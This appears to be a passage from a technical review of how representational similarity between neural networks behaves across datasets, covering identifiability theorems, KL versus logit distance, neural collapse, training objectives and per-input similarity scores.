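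This is another case of the frozen subspace, because $s-t$ is zero in every training example. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights on $s$ and $t$ by the same amount at every step, so the difference between the two weights stays at its starting value. Two linear models that start near zero therefore both divide the weight almost equally. In real networks, other factors can favor one feature, including how easily the layers can compute it and what the training objective rewards.

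Water is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why classifiers trained by gradient descent use such features even on easy tasks where they ought to succeed. They traced the problem to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that the misleading correlation creates in the training data.

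Two models trained on data that favor a shortcut may well adopt the same one. Their similarity could then stay high even where the shortcut fails, and both could represent a boat on a trailer as something other than a boat. High similarity on unfamiliar inputs is therefore no evidence that either model learned the intended feature.

The ReSi benchmark includes a test of whether similarity measures can detect when models rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues assigned one colour to each image category and added a small coloured dot at a random position in each training image. The dot's colour always matched the category for one group of models, matched in 75% of images for another, and was random for a third. Each group had five models with different random starts. They then compared the models' last hidden layers on test images with randomly coloured dots. The models trained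 with reliable dots lost accuracy on such images, which confirmed that they depended on the colour.

The benchmark scores each measure on how reliably it rates pairs from the same group above mixed pairs. Perfect separation scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.29 with three groups of five. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, CKA, RSA, Procrustes and a nearest-neighbour measure all scored 1.00 on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and linear regression scored 0.99. One version of canonical correlation analysis scored only 0.55.

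The measures did much worse on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The shortcut was a special token at the start of the sentence. CKA scored 0.38, RSA 0.47 and the nearest-neighbour measure 0.64, which was among the best results. The groups' accuracies clearly differed, so the measures missed a difference that affected behaviour. Each BERT model in a group started from a different pretrained copy, and differences between those copies may have masked the shortcut's effect.

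The image results show that common measures can detect different features once the probe set separates them. They don't show what scores the measures would give if the dots still matched the categories, as they do when a researcher tests only on training-like data. Because the groups had different training data, the test also doesn't establish how often two models trained on the same data come to rely on different features.

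### When equal outputs force similar representations

So far, the examples suggest that outputs say little about representations. For the last layer of many models, there is a theorem that points the other way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that assign probabilities to labels according to

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\left(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\left(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\right)},$$

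where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation of the input, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a vector that the model learns for each label. Many image classifiers have this form. So do language models such as GPT-2, for which the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

The proof is short. For any two labels $y$ and $y_0$, the sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

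$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If models A and B give the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must be equal too. Take $M$ such pairs of labels and let the differences between label vectors form the columns of the matrices $L_A$ and $L_B$. Then $L_A^{\top}f_A(x)=L_B^{\top}f_B(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f_B(x)=\left(L_B^{\top}\right)^{-1}L_A^{\top}\,f_A(x).$$

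The representations are equal up to an invertible linear map.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least $M+1$ labels. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly 800 to 1,600 dimensions. An image classifier with 1,000 categories and 2,048 dimensions in its last layer does not, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Roeder and colleagues' equation holds for inputs that have positive probability under the data distribution, because the theorem assumes equal outputs only on those inputs. But the linear map is built only from label vectors, so it does not depend on $x$. If the training inputs make the representations vary along all $M$ dimensions, the same map works on a new input exactly when the two models' output probabilities agree on that input. Training alone doesn't determine whether they agree, so it doesn't determine whether a perfect alignment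 map for this layer transfers.

CKA can change even when the map transfers perfectly, as in the earlier example where one of model B's units was ten times smaller than model A's. Two models could therefore have identical outputs on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, even though the CKA score between them differs across the two sets.

The theorem also does not constrain earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more linearly related than three earlier ones. In smaller models of image patches, linear similarity rose with more training data and larger networks. Both results fit the theory, but neither experiment tested unfamiliar inputs.

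### Almost equal outputs are not enough

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this depends on what "nearly equal" means. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

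$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p_A(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs from the data distribution. It is zero when the outputs are equal. The researchers showed that for models of the same form as before, with at least $M+1$ labels, the KL divergence can be as small as one likes while the representations remain far from any linear relation.

KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose model A assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.998 for dog, 0.0019 for cat and 0.0001 for truck, and model B swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.005. But model A makes cat 19 times as likely as truck, model B does the reverse, and the last layer has to encode those ratios. As a result, dog photographs may lie near cats in model A's representation while lying near trucks in model B's.

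Nielsen and colleagues construct two models by arranging the categories in clusters, rearranging the clusters in the second model, and then lengthening the label vectors so that both models become more certain of the same top label. In a simulation, this reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations, stayed at or below 0.001. Two models can therefore both reach almost zero loss on data with one correct label per input and still have very different representations.

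Nielsen and colleagues also found an example in two classifiers with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. The KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which the paper describes as close, although it was larger than at the start of the simulation. The example therefore better supports the weaker claim that equally good models can have dissimilar representations. The last layer also had only two dimensions, which left little room for ten categories except around a circle. Models with hundreds of dimensions may be less likely to differ in which clusters are neighbours.

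A stricter measure of closeness between models does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so that unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of representation dimensions. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the bound to be informative, even with two dimensions.

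A simpler distance appears in follow-up work by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the scores $f(x)^{\top}g(y)$ that a model converts into probabilities. The squared logit distance is the average, over the data distribution, of

$$\lVert u_A(x)-u_B(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $u(x)$ lists a model's logits after subtracting their mean. A small logit distance guarantees a high average canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough along all $M$ dimensions. In the dog example, the squared distance is about 17, although the KL divergence is 0.005.

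If no label has a probability below some $\tau$, the squared logit distance is at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With $\tau=0.001$, that factor is about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a squared distance of up to about 190. This matters for distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to copy the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved its representations better than students trained in the usual way, by minimising KL divergence.

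All these guarantees depend on averages over the data distribution. If one input in a million is of some unusual kind, the two models' squared logit distance could be 1,000 on those inputs and add only 0.001 to the average. For inputs that never occur in the distribution, even the strictest of these distances puts no limit on how much the models can differ.

### Unfamiliar inputs can also make models more alike

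Models' outputs may converge on unfamiliar inputs, although everything above suggests they would drift apart. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs often approached a constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best prediction that doesn't depend on the input, which for a classifier is the share of each category in the training data.

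Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text with several types of network. To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to the constant. Networks trained to predict a number along with its uncertainty predicted more uncertainty on less familiar inputs, as the constant prediction would require, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

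They explain this by the directions that each layer's weights pass on. In networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, representations of familiar inputs lay mostly within the few directions that the next layer responded to strongly. Representations of rotated or noisy images lay more outside them, so the signal weakened from layer to layer. In the last layers, the fixed terms that a network adds regardless of the input dominated and produced nearly the constant prediction. A linear network with no leftover weights similarly ignores any variation absent from its training data.

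The drift towards a constant is probably a better guide to sketches or medical scans than the proofs that appear to contradict it. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews these proofs, which show that networks built from ReLU units become linear far from the origin and can be extremely confident there. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, such as an image whose pixel values are multiplied by a million. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content or quality of images within the usual range of pixel values, and their theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size, so both results can be correct.

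If the outputs of two classifiers trained on the same data drift towards the same category frequencies, they become more alike as they lose information about the input. It is less clear whether the classifiers' representations also become more similar. CKA subtracts the average representation and ignores overall scale, so neither a shared constant nor uniform shrinkage raises the score, which depends on the variation that remains.

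The score could still be high if the remaining variation is simple and common to both models. Suppose each model has one unit for brightness and one for a feature the other model lacks, and that these three features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1 on familiar images. CKA is then 0.5. Now suppose that on unfamiliar images the variance of brightness falls to 0.25 and the variance of the other two features falls to 0.01. CKA rises to 0.998, although each model has lost 87% of its variance and almost all that remains is brightness.

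This last step is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not compare representations between models. It is one possible explanation for why some vision models have highly similar representations on satellite images and tissue slides, but nobody has tested it there. A researcher could check by measuring how much the representations vary on each dataset, and along how many directions, before scaling them to a common length. If both models' representations vary much less on the unfamiliar images and the similarity score is still high, the similarity may come mainly from both models losing the same information.

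## How the training objective affects consistency across inputs

The training objective, the quantity a model is trained to optimise, determines which differences between inputs the model has to represent and which it can ignore. In the 64-model study described earlier, Ciernik and colleagues found that the objective predicts how well similarity scores carry over from one dataset to another, and that it matters more than network design or size. Scores were most consistent between models trained without labels and least consistent between classifiers and caption-trained models. But models with different objectives had often learned from different data too, so it is hard to tell which is responsible.

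### What each objective rewards

A supervised image classifier learns by minimising $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label of image $x$. This loss does not reward the model for representing differences between images with the same label. A classifier trained only to distinguish dogs from cars can ignore breed, pose and background unless they help separate the two classes.

Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the images themselves, and the term covers quite different tasks. A method called SimCLR makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the model to match them. It minimises a loss known as InfoNCE,

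$$-\ln\frac{\exp\!\left(s(x,x^+)/t\right)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\!\left(s(x,x')/t\right)},$$

where $s$ is the similarity between two vectors that the network computes, $x^+$ is the other version of the same photograph, and the sum covers $x^+$ and versions of other photographs. The temperature $t$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss rewards features that distinguish one photograph from another and survive the alterations, so the model can ignore exact colours if recolouring changes them. Masked autoencoders instead hide parts of an image and reconstruct them, which requires more fine detail. Some older methods train a network to work out how far an image has been rotated or how its shuffled pieces fit together.

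Image-text models such as CLIP also learn by matching, but they match each image to its caption. A caption like "a brown dog on a beach" encourages the model to represent the dog's colour and the beach, but not the position of the dog's tail.

All these objectives allow a model to discard information but don't require it to, and models often keep more than they need. How much they discard depends on the details of training, and researchers have studied this most closely in classifiers.

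### What classifiers discard within a category

If training continues after a classifier gets every training image right, the differences between its last hidden layer's representations of images in the same category shrink towards zero. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. In the earlier notation, the ratio $V_W/V_M$ of within-class to between-class variance approaches zero. The category averages also tend to become equally spaced.

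If collapse were complete, similarity on the training data would not indicate whether two classifiers relied on the same features. Each training image's representation would depend only on its label, so any two fully collapsed classifiers with the same labels would have a CKA of 1 on their shared training images.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that its representations collapsed for the training images but not for test images of the same ten categories. Two classifiers' representations could therefore match perfectly on training images and differ on new images, even if the new images belong to the same categories.

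The main risk with categories a classifier never learned is that it has discarded the features needed to tell them apart. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design on ImageNet with nine different classification losses. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to classify images from other datasets. Compared with the standard loss, cosine softmax raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.9% but lowered accuracy at identifying car models from 60.3% to 36.7%. Accuracy on cat and dog breeds fell only from 92.0% to 91.1%, probably because ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds.

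The loss functions that beat the standard one on ImageNet also reduced variation within categories, which Kornblith and colleagues think explains both the better results on ImageNet and the worse results elsewhere. The features got worse only in the layers near the output. When they retrained the whole network on the car images, the two losses both gave 91.3% accuracy.

Different layers of a single network show the same trade-off. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained a network on 100 ImageNet categories, using one technique to limit collapse in its main part and another to encourage collapse in the layers after it. The collapsed layers had a lower error rate than the main part on the original categories (12.6% against 15.5%) but a much higher one on eight other image datasets (66.4% against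 41.9%).

None of these experiments compared two models' representations of categories that neither had learned. They show that a collapsed layer retains less usable information about such categories, which leaves less for two models to have in common. But the models' similarity score need not fall, because they could still share the variation that remains.

Full collapse also doesn't explain how similar large classifiers are on their own training data. It would produce a CKA near 1 on ImageNet-1k's training images, but Ciernik and colleagues found low CKA on those images for a group made up mostly of classifiers, so these models must be far from full collapse. They may also have collapsed to different degrees because their training recipes differ, and that alone could lower their similarity.

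### Similar models and consistent models

Ciernik and colleagues studied 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text models. Two models can share an objective or have different ones, which gives six possible combinations, and the study calculated similarity consistency separately for each.

Pairs of self-supervised models had the highest consistency, and self-supervised models also had above-average consistency when paired with supervised or image-text models. Among pairs with a shared objective, supervised models had the lowest consistency. Consistency was even lower between supervised and image-text models.

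Image-text models had the most similar representations on average, regardless of their design or training data, but their similarity scores were not the most consistent. The following made-up scores illustrate the difference between high similarity and high consistency.

| | Photographs | Tissue slides | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three image-text pairs | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.90, 0.88 | −0.33 |
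| Three self-supervised pairs | 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.998 |

The image-text scores in this example barely change and never fall below 0.86, but their order changes, so the consistency is negative. The self-supervised scores are much lower and change by up to 0.20, but their order and relative spacing hardly change. Someone who needs two models with similar representations on every dataset would choose from the image-text group, even though its consistency is lower.

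Which datasets caused inconsistency also depended on the objective. For pairs of self-supervised models, scores agreed well across nearly all datasets, with Aircraft the main exception. When a supervised model was paired with an image-text model, scores agreed better among datasets with many kinds of object than between those datasets and ones with a single subject, such as flowers. Pascal VOC contains many kinds of object but behaved more like a single-subject dataset for these pairs. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to the lack of background in its images, which they had cropped tightly around each object.

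For pairs of a supervised and an image-text model, the training objective mattered more on natural images than on images far from the training data. Their consistency was lower and more variable among the 16 datasets of natural images than among the other seven, which include satellite and medical images and are out-of-distribution for many of the models. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised models represent natural images through their training labels and image-text models through richer descriptions, while both use more general features for unfamiliar images. Another possible explanation is that the task varies more among the natural datasets, since some contain the categories that the classifiers learned and others require much finer distinctions.

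The advantage of self-supervised models did not depend on using linear CKA. A version of RSA that compares the order of distances showed the same pattern across objectives. With a form of CKA that gives weight mainly to very similar images, the objective still mattered most, but pairs of supervised models became more consistent than pairs of image-text models. Models trained on ImageNet-21k also overtook those trained on ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-21k has nearly 22,000 categories, many of them very specific, so its classifiers need to retain finer detail.

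Network design had little effect. Pairs of convolutional networks were about as consistent as pairs of transformers, and pairs with one of each were slightly less consistent. Size mattered somewhat more, though less than the training objective. Models of similar size had more consistent scores than models of very different sizes.

### Objective or training data?

In Ciernik and colleagues' collection, models with different objectives had mostly been trained on different images. The table counts the models by objective and training data.

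| Objective | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k, alone or with 1k | 142–700 million images | Billions of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Image-text | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Differences in training images can't easily explain why the self-supervised models were more consistent than the supervised ones, because most models of both kinds learned from ImageNet-1k. But no supervised model shared its training data with any image-text model, so the published comparison can't show whether the low consistency between these two groups comes from the objective, the data or both.

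The training objectives also overlap somewhat between groups, because the supervised group includes four BEiT models, which first learn to fill in hidden parts of images and then learn from labels.

Ciernik and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with six reference models, one for each combination of the three objectives and two designs (a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer). They compared each reference model with all the supervised, self-supervised and image-text models, one group at a time. Every reference model had the most consistent similarity to the self-supervised group, even those trained with a supervised or image-text objective.

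This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on one design or size. The training data could still explain it, because the reference models also learned from different images, and each was compared with the same mixed groups as before. If supervised models represented unfamiliar images erratically, their similarity to other models should be inconsistent whatever the other models were. But it was more consistent when the other models were self-supervised, which suggests that the makeup of the comparison group also affects consistency.

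In a second experiment, Ciernik and colleagues held the objective fixed and changed the data. They compared two versions of each of four convolutional classifiers, one trained on ImageNet-1k and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and forests. Pairs of scene-trained models were more consistent than pairs of ImageNet-trained models. The researchers' explanation is that narrower data leaves fewer workable solutions, so the scene-trained models may have converged on a specialised way of representing images rather than a general one.

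Four models make only six pairs, so this result is fragile. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.75 across six of them would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.97. Averaging over many datasets helps only partly, since each dataset uses the same six pairs. The experiment still suggests that training data can affect consistency when the objective is the same.

### Sharing images and sharing labels

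The clearest way to separate the effects of data and task is to train models for that purpose. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models and controlled how many training examples or tasks each pair shared. In one set of experiments, both models learned the same categories but shared only a chosen fraction of the images in each category.

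Varying the task was harder because models that share more categories normally share more images too. Li and colleagues made a dataset of images that each contain a shape, a digit and a colour, and trained both models on all of the images, varying which labels each learned. At the lowest level of overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two properties, with one in common. At the highest level, both learned all three.

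*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that models sharing more data or more of the task generally had more similar representations, and that sharing both had the strongest effect. The final version describes the evidence as clear for classification and weaker for language generation.

The experiment with fixed images supports the view that the task itself affects similarity, but it also changed how detailed the labels were. At the lowest overlap, one model had 8 categories and the other had 10, while at the highest, each had 800. A model with 800 categories has to represent all three properties, so two such models might be more similar partly because neither can discard much. Training both models on the eight shapes alone would test this, since they would share the whole task but have only eight labels.

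Li and colleagues also define "task" narrowly, as the type of data a model learns to process within one form of training, so each comparison changes the labels or texts and keeps the loss the same. Their results concern how similar two models are but don't show whether self-supervised learning makes that similarity more consistent across datasets.

### Three explanations for the self-supervised advantage

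Ciernik and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. They favor the one that supervised and image-text models fit their representations too closely to the categories in their training data, so these representations work poorly on datasets without those categories. Self-supervised models have no fixed categories to fit.

The experiments on collapse make this explanation plausible for classifiers, but some of Ciernik and colleagues' results fit it less well. The Aircraft dataset was inconsistent for pairs of self-supervised models too, and the scene-trained classifiers were more consistent than the ImageNet classifiers on a collection of datasets that mostly show objects. A better test would train one architecture on the same images with coarse labels, fine labels and no labels. If fitting to categories is the cause, consistency should fall mainly on datasets that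 require distinctions the training labels leave out.

The second explanation is the choice of layer. For a classifier, the study used the layer that feeds directly into the label scores, and for an image-text model it used the output that the loss compares with captions. Self-supervised methods usually add further layers during training and discard them afterwards, so the layer that remains is further from the loss. This distance could matter. Using CKA on ImageNet images, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with nine different losses had similar representations through most of their depth and differed consistently only in about the last third.

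One could test this explanation by comparing classifiers at an earlier layer, or self-supervised models at the layers that are normally discarded. If the gap in consistency closed, the choice of layer would be the likely cause. The classifier layer shouldn't be too close to the input, because representations there are similar across models for uninteresting reasons.

The third explanation is that the self-supervised models learned from very different tasks, which could raise consistency without making any pair's similarity more stable. In the simple model used earlier, which splits each similarity score into a lasting part and a dataset-specific part, consistency also rises when the lasting parts differ more between pairs.

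Suppose the dataset-specific part has a standard deviation of 0.1 in two groups of models, while the lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Consistency is then 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, although individual scores are equally unstable in both. The self-supervised group probably has large lasting differences, because it combines much stronger recent models with one network trained to detect rotation and another trained to solve jigsaw puzzles. These differences could also explain why even supervised reference models were most consistent when compared with this group.

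This explanation is probably incomplete. In the raw scores, the pairs that varied most across datasets were mainly supervised, while some self-supervised and some image-text pairs were stable. This suggests that supervised pairs really are less stable, and that the image-text group's lower consistency may come partly from its models being so alike that small changes can reorder the pairs.

Subtracting a model pair's similarity score on one dataset from its score on another removes the part that stays the same across datasets, so the variance of these differences across pairs is twice the variance of the dataset-specific part. Comparing this variance between training objectives would show which objectives give less stable scores, without favoring a group of models for being diverse. Repeating the original analysis with only closely related self-supervised methods would also help.

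### Two objectives that learn the same order

Even two self-supervised models that learn the same relationships between images can represent them with different geometries. Shi and colleagues proved this for InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. Both are contrastive objectives, which train a model to bring matching inputs together and push others apart.

The proof uses a simplified setting with a finite set of inputs. Every pair of inputs has a true similarity $K_\star(x,x')$, which is 1 for an input with itself. The probability that $x'$ is the matching partner of $x$ is proportional to the overall frequency of $x'$ multiplied by $\exp(K_\star(x,x')/t)$. InfoNCE at temperature $t$ fits the logarithm of this exponential factor and so recovers $K_\star$. The spectral loss fits the factor itself, so its representations have similarities $\exp((K_\star-1)/t)$ once they are scaled to length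 one.

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $D=2-2K$. If $D_\star$ is the squared distance in the InfoNCE model, the squared distance in the spectral model is therefore

$$D_{\text{spectral}}=2\left(1-e^{-D_\star/(2t)}\right).$$

This function always increases with $D_\star$, so with enough training data both models rank all distances in the same order and have the same nearest neighbours. But it flattens as $D_\star$ grows, so large distances become almost equal in the spectral model. With $t=0.1$, squared distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6 in the InfoNCE model become about 1.26, 1.99 and 2.00 in the spectral one. Lowering only the InfoNCE temperature does not have this effect, because it multiplies every squared distance by the same number.

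In this idealised case, changing only the probe set can change CKA. For three inputs with the distances above, CKA between the two models is about 0.89. If all three squared distances are a hundred times smaller, the curve is nearly straight over that range and CKA is above 0.999. The two models would look almost identical on a set of very similar images and less alike on a varied set, although their orderings match exactly on both.

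Shi and colleagues confirmed the theorem by computing the best solutions in their simplified world. When both models in a pair had about 17 billion training examples, 94 of the 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight test inputs identically. The difference in geometry remained even with far more data.

The prediction failed for image networks trained with the two losses on 500,000 images from an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. All 64 pairs disagreed even about which inputs were nearest neighbours. Fitting any increasing curve between the two models' distances, instead of a straight line, removed only about 15% of the mismatch that the line left. The theorem shows that different objectives can change the geometry without changing the order of the distances, but most of the difference between these trained networks has some other cause.

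### Language models

There is no comparable evidence for language models. Vision models suit this kind of study because researchers have trained them with many objectives, as Ciernik and colleagues point out. Most large language models are first trained to predict the next token, so a collection of them would vary mainly in data, size and later training.

Li and colleagues trained small language models on Shakespeare and on simple children's stories, varying how much text the models shared, and tested some of them on encyclopedia articles as unfamiliar text. All of the models learned to predict text, so the experiments don't compare training objectives. The mathematical results of Nielsen and colleagues also cover next-token prediction, but they compare models of the same form whose outputs are nearly equal, so they don't address differences between objectives either.

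A closer equivalent would compare models that predict the next token, models that fill in missing words and models that match related passages, all trained on the same text. Researchers could then measure the similarity of every pair on several kinds of writing, including some absent from training. Until someone does this, the finding that self-supervised models are more consistent has been shown only for vision. It may not extend to language models, even though next-token prediction is also self-supervised, because it may depend on the variety of self-supervised tasks in the vision collection.

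## Finding the inputs on which models disagree

Two networks with a high overall similarity score can still represent some images differently. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers' overall CKA was above 0.9, but on average 710 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had individual similarity scores below 0.85. The two networks also tended to give these images different labels.

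The individual score is the one behind the experiment with distorted images described earlier. For input $i$, it is the cosine $s_i$ between row $i$ of one model's centred Gram matrix $K$ and row $i$ of the other's, $L$. Since CKA is the cosine between the whole matrices, it is a weighted sum of these scores:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i \frac{\lVert K_i\rVert\,\lVert L_i\rVert}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}\,s_i.$$

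Inputs far from the average have long rows, so they count most. In the three-input example from the start, where CKA was 0.78, inputs 1 and 3 each score 0.88 and input 2 scores −0.88. The models place input 2 on opposite sides of the average, but this disagreement barely affects CKA because input 2 has a weight of only 1/26, compared with 12/26 for each of the others.

An image's score still depends on the other images in the probe set, because they make up the rest of its row. The score also describes only one pair of models. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) tried to avoid both limits by rotating the representations of many models into one shared space.

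### Scoring an input in a shared space

The method, barycentric alignment, has a fitting stage and a scoring stage:

1. Run all the models on the same fitting inputs, and pad the shorter representations with zeros.
2. Average the models' representations of each input to get a first template.
3. Rotate each model's representations as close to the template as possible, using the Procrustes solution.
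4. Replace the template with the average of the rotated representations, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it barely changes. The final template is the barycentre, or centre of mass, of the models.
5. Keep the rotations fixed and apply them to new inputs.

If $z_{pj}$ is model $p$'s rotated representation of new input $j$, the input's score is the average cosine over all pairs of the $N$ models:

$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos(z_{pj},z_{qj}).$$

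Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet validation images and scored the other 5,000. To check the shared space, they took an image's representation from one model and looked for the nearest representation in another. In a pool of 21 supervised vision models, the nearest representation came from the same image 64–87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance.

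Images on which one group of models disagreed also tended to be images on which other groups disagreed. Scores from convolutional networks correlated highly with scores from transformers, and scores from supervised models with scores from self-supervised ones. Untrained networks gave largely unrelated scores, so the pattern comes from training. The paper reports the same pattern for large and small models, but its alignment results for the large models are identical to those for the supervised transformers, which include some small networks. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the comparison between large and small models less certain.

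Models agreed most on typical images. An image's agreement score correlated strongly with how close the image lay to the average of its category, and it rose with the number of models that gave the image the same label, right or wrong. Cluttered or ambiguous images scored low. The score had no significant relationship with how memorable, nameable or recognisable people found pictures from THINGS, a separate collection of object photographs.

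Some of the advantage of typical images may come from how the rotations were fitted. The 45,000 fitting images include about 45 from each category, which provides plenty of evidence about where the category's average should go but less about where an atypical member should go.

For language, Saha and colleagues scored six-word sentences and measured the effect of each property with the others held constant. The figures are partial correlations, averaged over four groups of language models.

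| Property of the sentence | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|
| Predictability (probability under GPT-2) | 0.19 |
| Refers to thoughts or intentions | 0.15 |
| Easy to picture | 0.14 |
| Refers to places | 0.09 |
| Frequency in general use | 0.04 |
| Emotionally arousing | −0.09 |
| Plausible | −0.13 |

Models agreed most about plain descriptions of everyday scenes and least about technical statements, fragments and web clutter. But these effects are small, and even predictability accounts for less than 4% of the variation that the other properties leave unexplained. The negative figure for plausibility is odd, but it applies only after controlling for predictability, which probably captures much of what makes a sentence plausible.

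A cosine score also depends on where zero lies. Suppose that after rotation two models represent an input as $m_A+s$ and $m_B+s$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the models' averages, each of length 1, and the three vectors are perpendicular. The models agree completely about $s$, the input's position relative to the average, but the cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s\rVert^2},$$

which is 0.8 if $s$ has length 2 and 0.2 if it has length 0.5. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found a gap of this kind across 44 vision and language models. Between language models, the average cosine for a single concept, such as "dog", was 0.36, but the cosine for the direction from one concept to another was 0.91. For vision models the figures were 0.41 and 0.73. A low cosine for one input therefore doesn't establish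 that the models disagree about how it relates to other inputs.

### When the shared space is the problem

The bigger weakness is that the rotations depend on the inputs used to fit them, so a poor score on an unusual input may come from the fit. Suppose two models have identical two-dimensional representations, but all the fitting inputs lie along the first dimension. These inputs don't determine the sign of the second dimension. If the procedure flips that sign for model B, a new input at (1, 1) in model A is mapped to (1, −1) for model B, and the cosine is 0. Refitting with inputs that vary along both dimensions would raise it to 1. This is the same failure that alignment maps show outside their fitting data, but here it affects the score of a single input.

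Saha and colleagues tested this by leaving whole groups of images out of the fit. When they fitted the rotations without any birds, the scores of bird images were largely uncorrelated with their scores from a fit that included birds. The same happened when they left out animals. But fitting on birds alone gave bird images nearly the same scores as fitting on everything. They conclude that the method does not generalise reliably to strongly out-of-distribution inputs, the inputs that matter most here.

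A figure caption in the same paper appears to contradict this by describing strong generalisation to out-of-distribution data. Saha and colleagues applied rotations fitted on ImageNet to THINGS and found that the pattern of agreement between groups of models was almost the same as on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99. The test with missing birds is more informative, because THINGS consists of photographs of objects, many of them similar to ImageNet's, and because the comparison concerns which groups of models give similar scores. Several groups could give the same wrong score for the same reason, such as a gap in the fitting data.

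In one experiment with language models, most of the apparent disagreement on out-of-distribution inputs came from the fitted rotations. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, used a similar procedure to combine five small models from different organisations. They fitted the shared space on eight kinds of English text and tested whether an input's representation from one model was nearest to the same input's representation from another. This worked for 92% of new inputs of the same eight kinds but only 45% of inputs in code or other languages. When they added code and other languages to the fit, the success rate rose to 84% on held-out examples of those inputs and fell only to 90% on the original eight kinds.

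Mathematical expressions did even worse, at 30%, in an easier test with ten candidates, where chance was 10%. Lists and commands, which were also absent from the fit, reached 90%. Gabriel and colleagues report the benefit of refitting only for code and other languages, so it is unclear whether the models represent mathematical notation differently. Each kind of input also had only ten test items.

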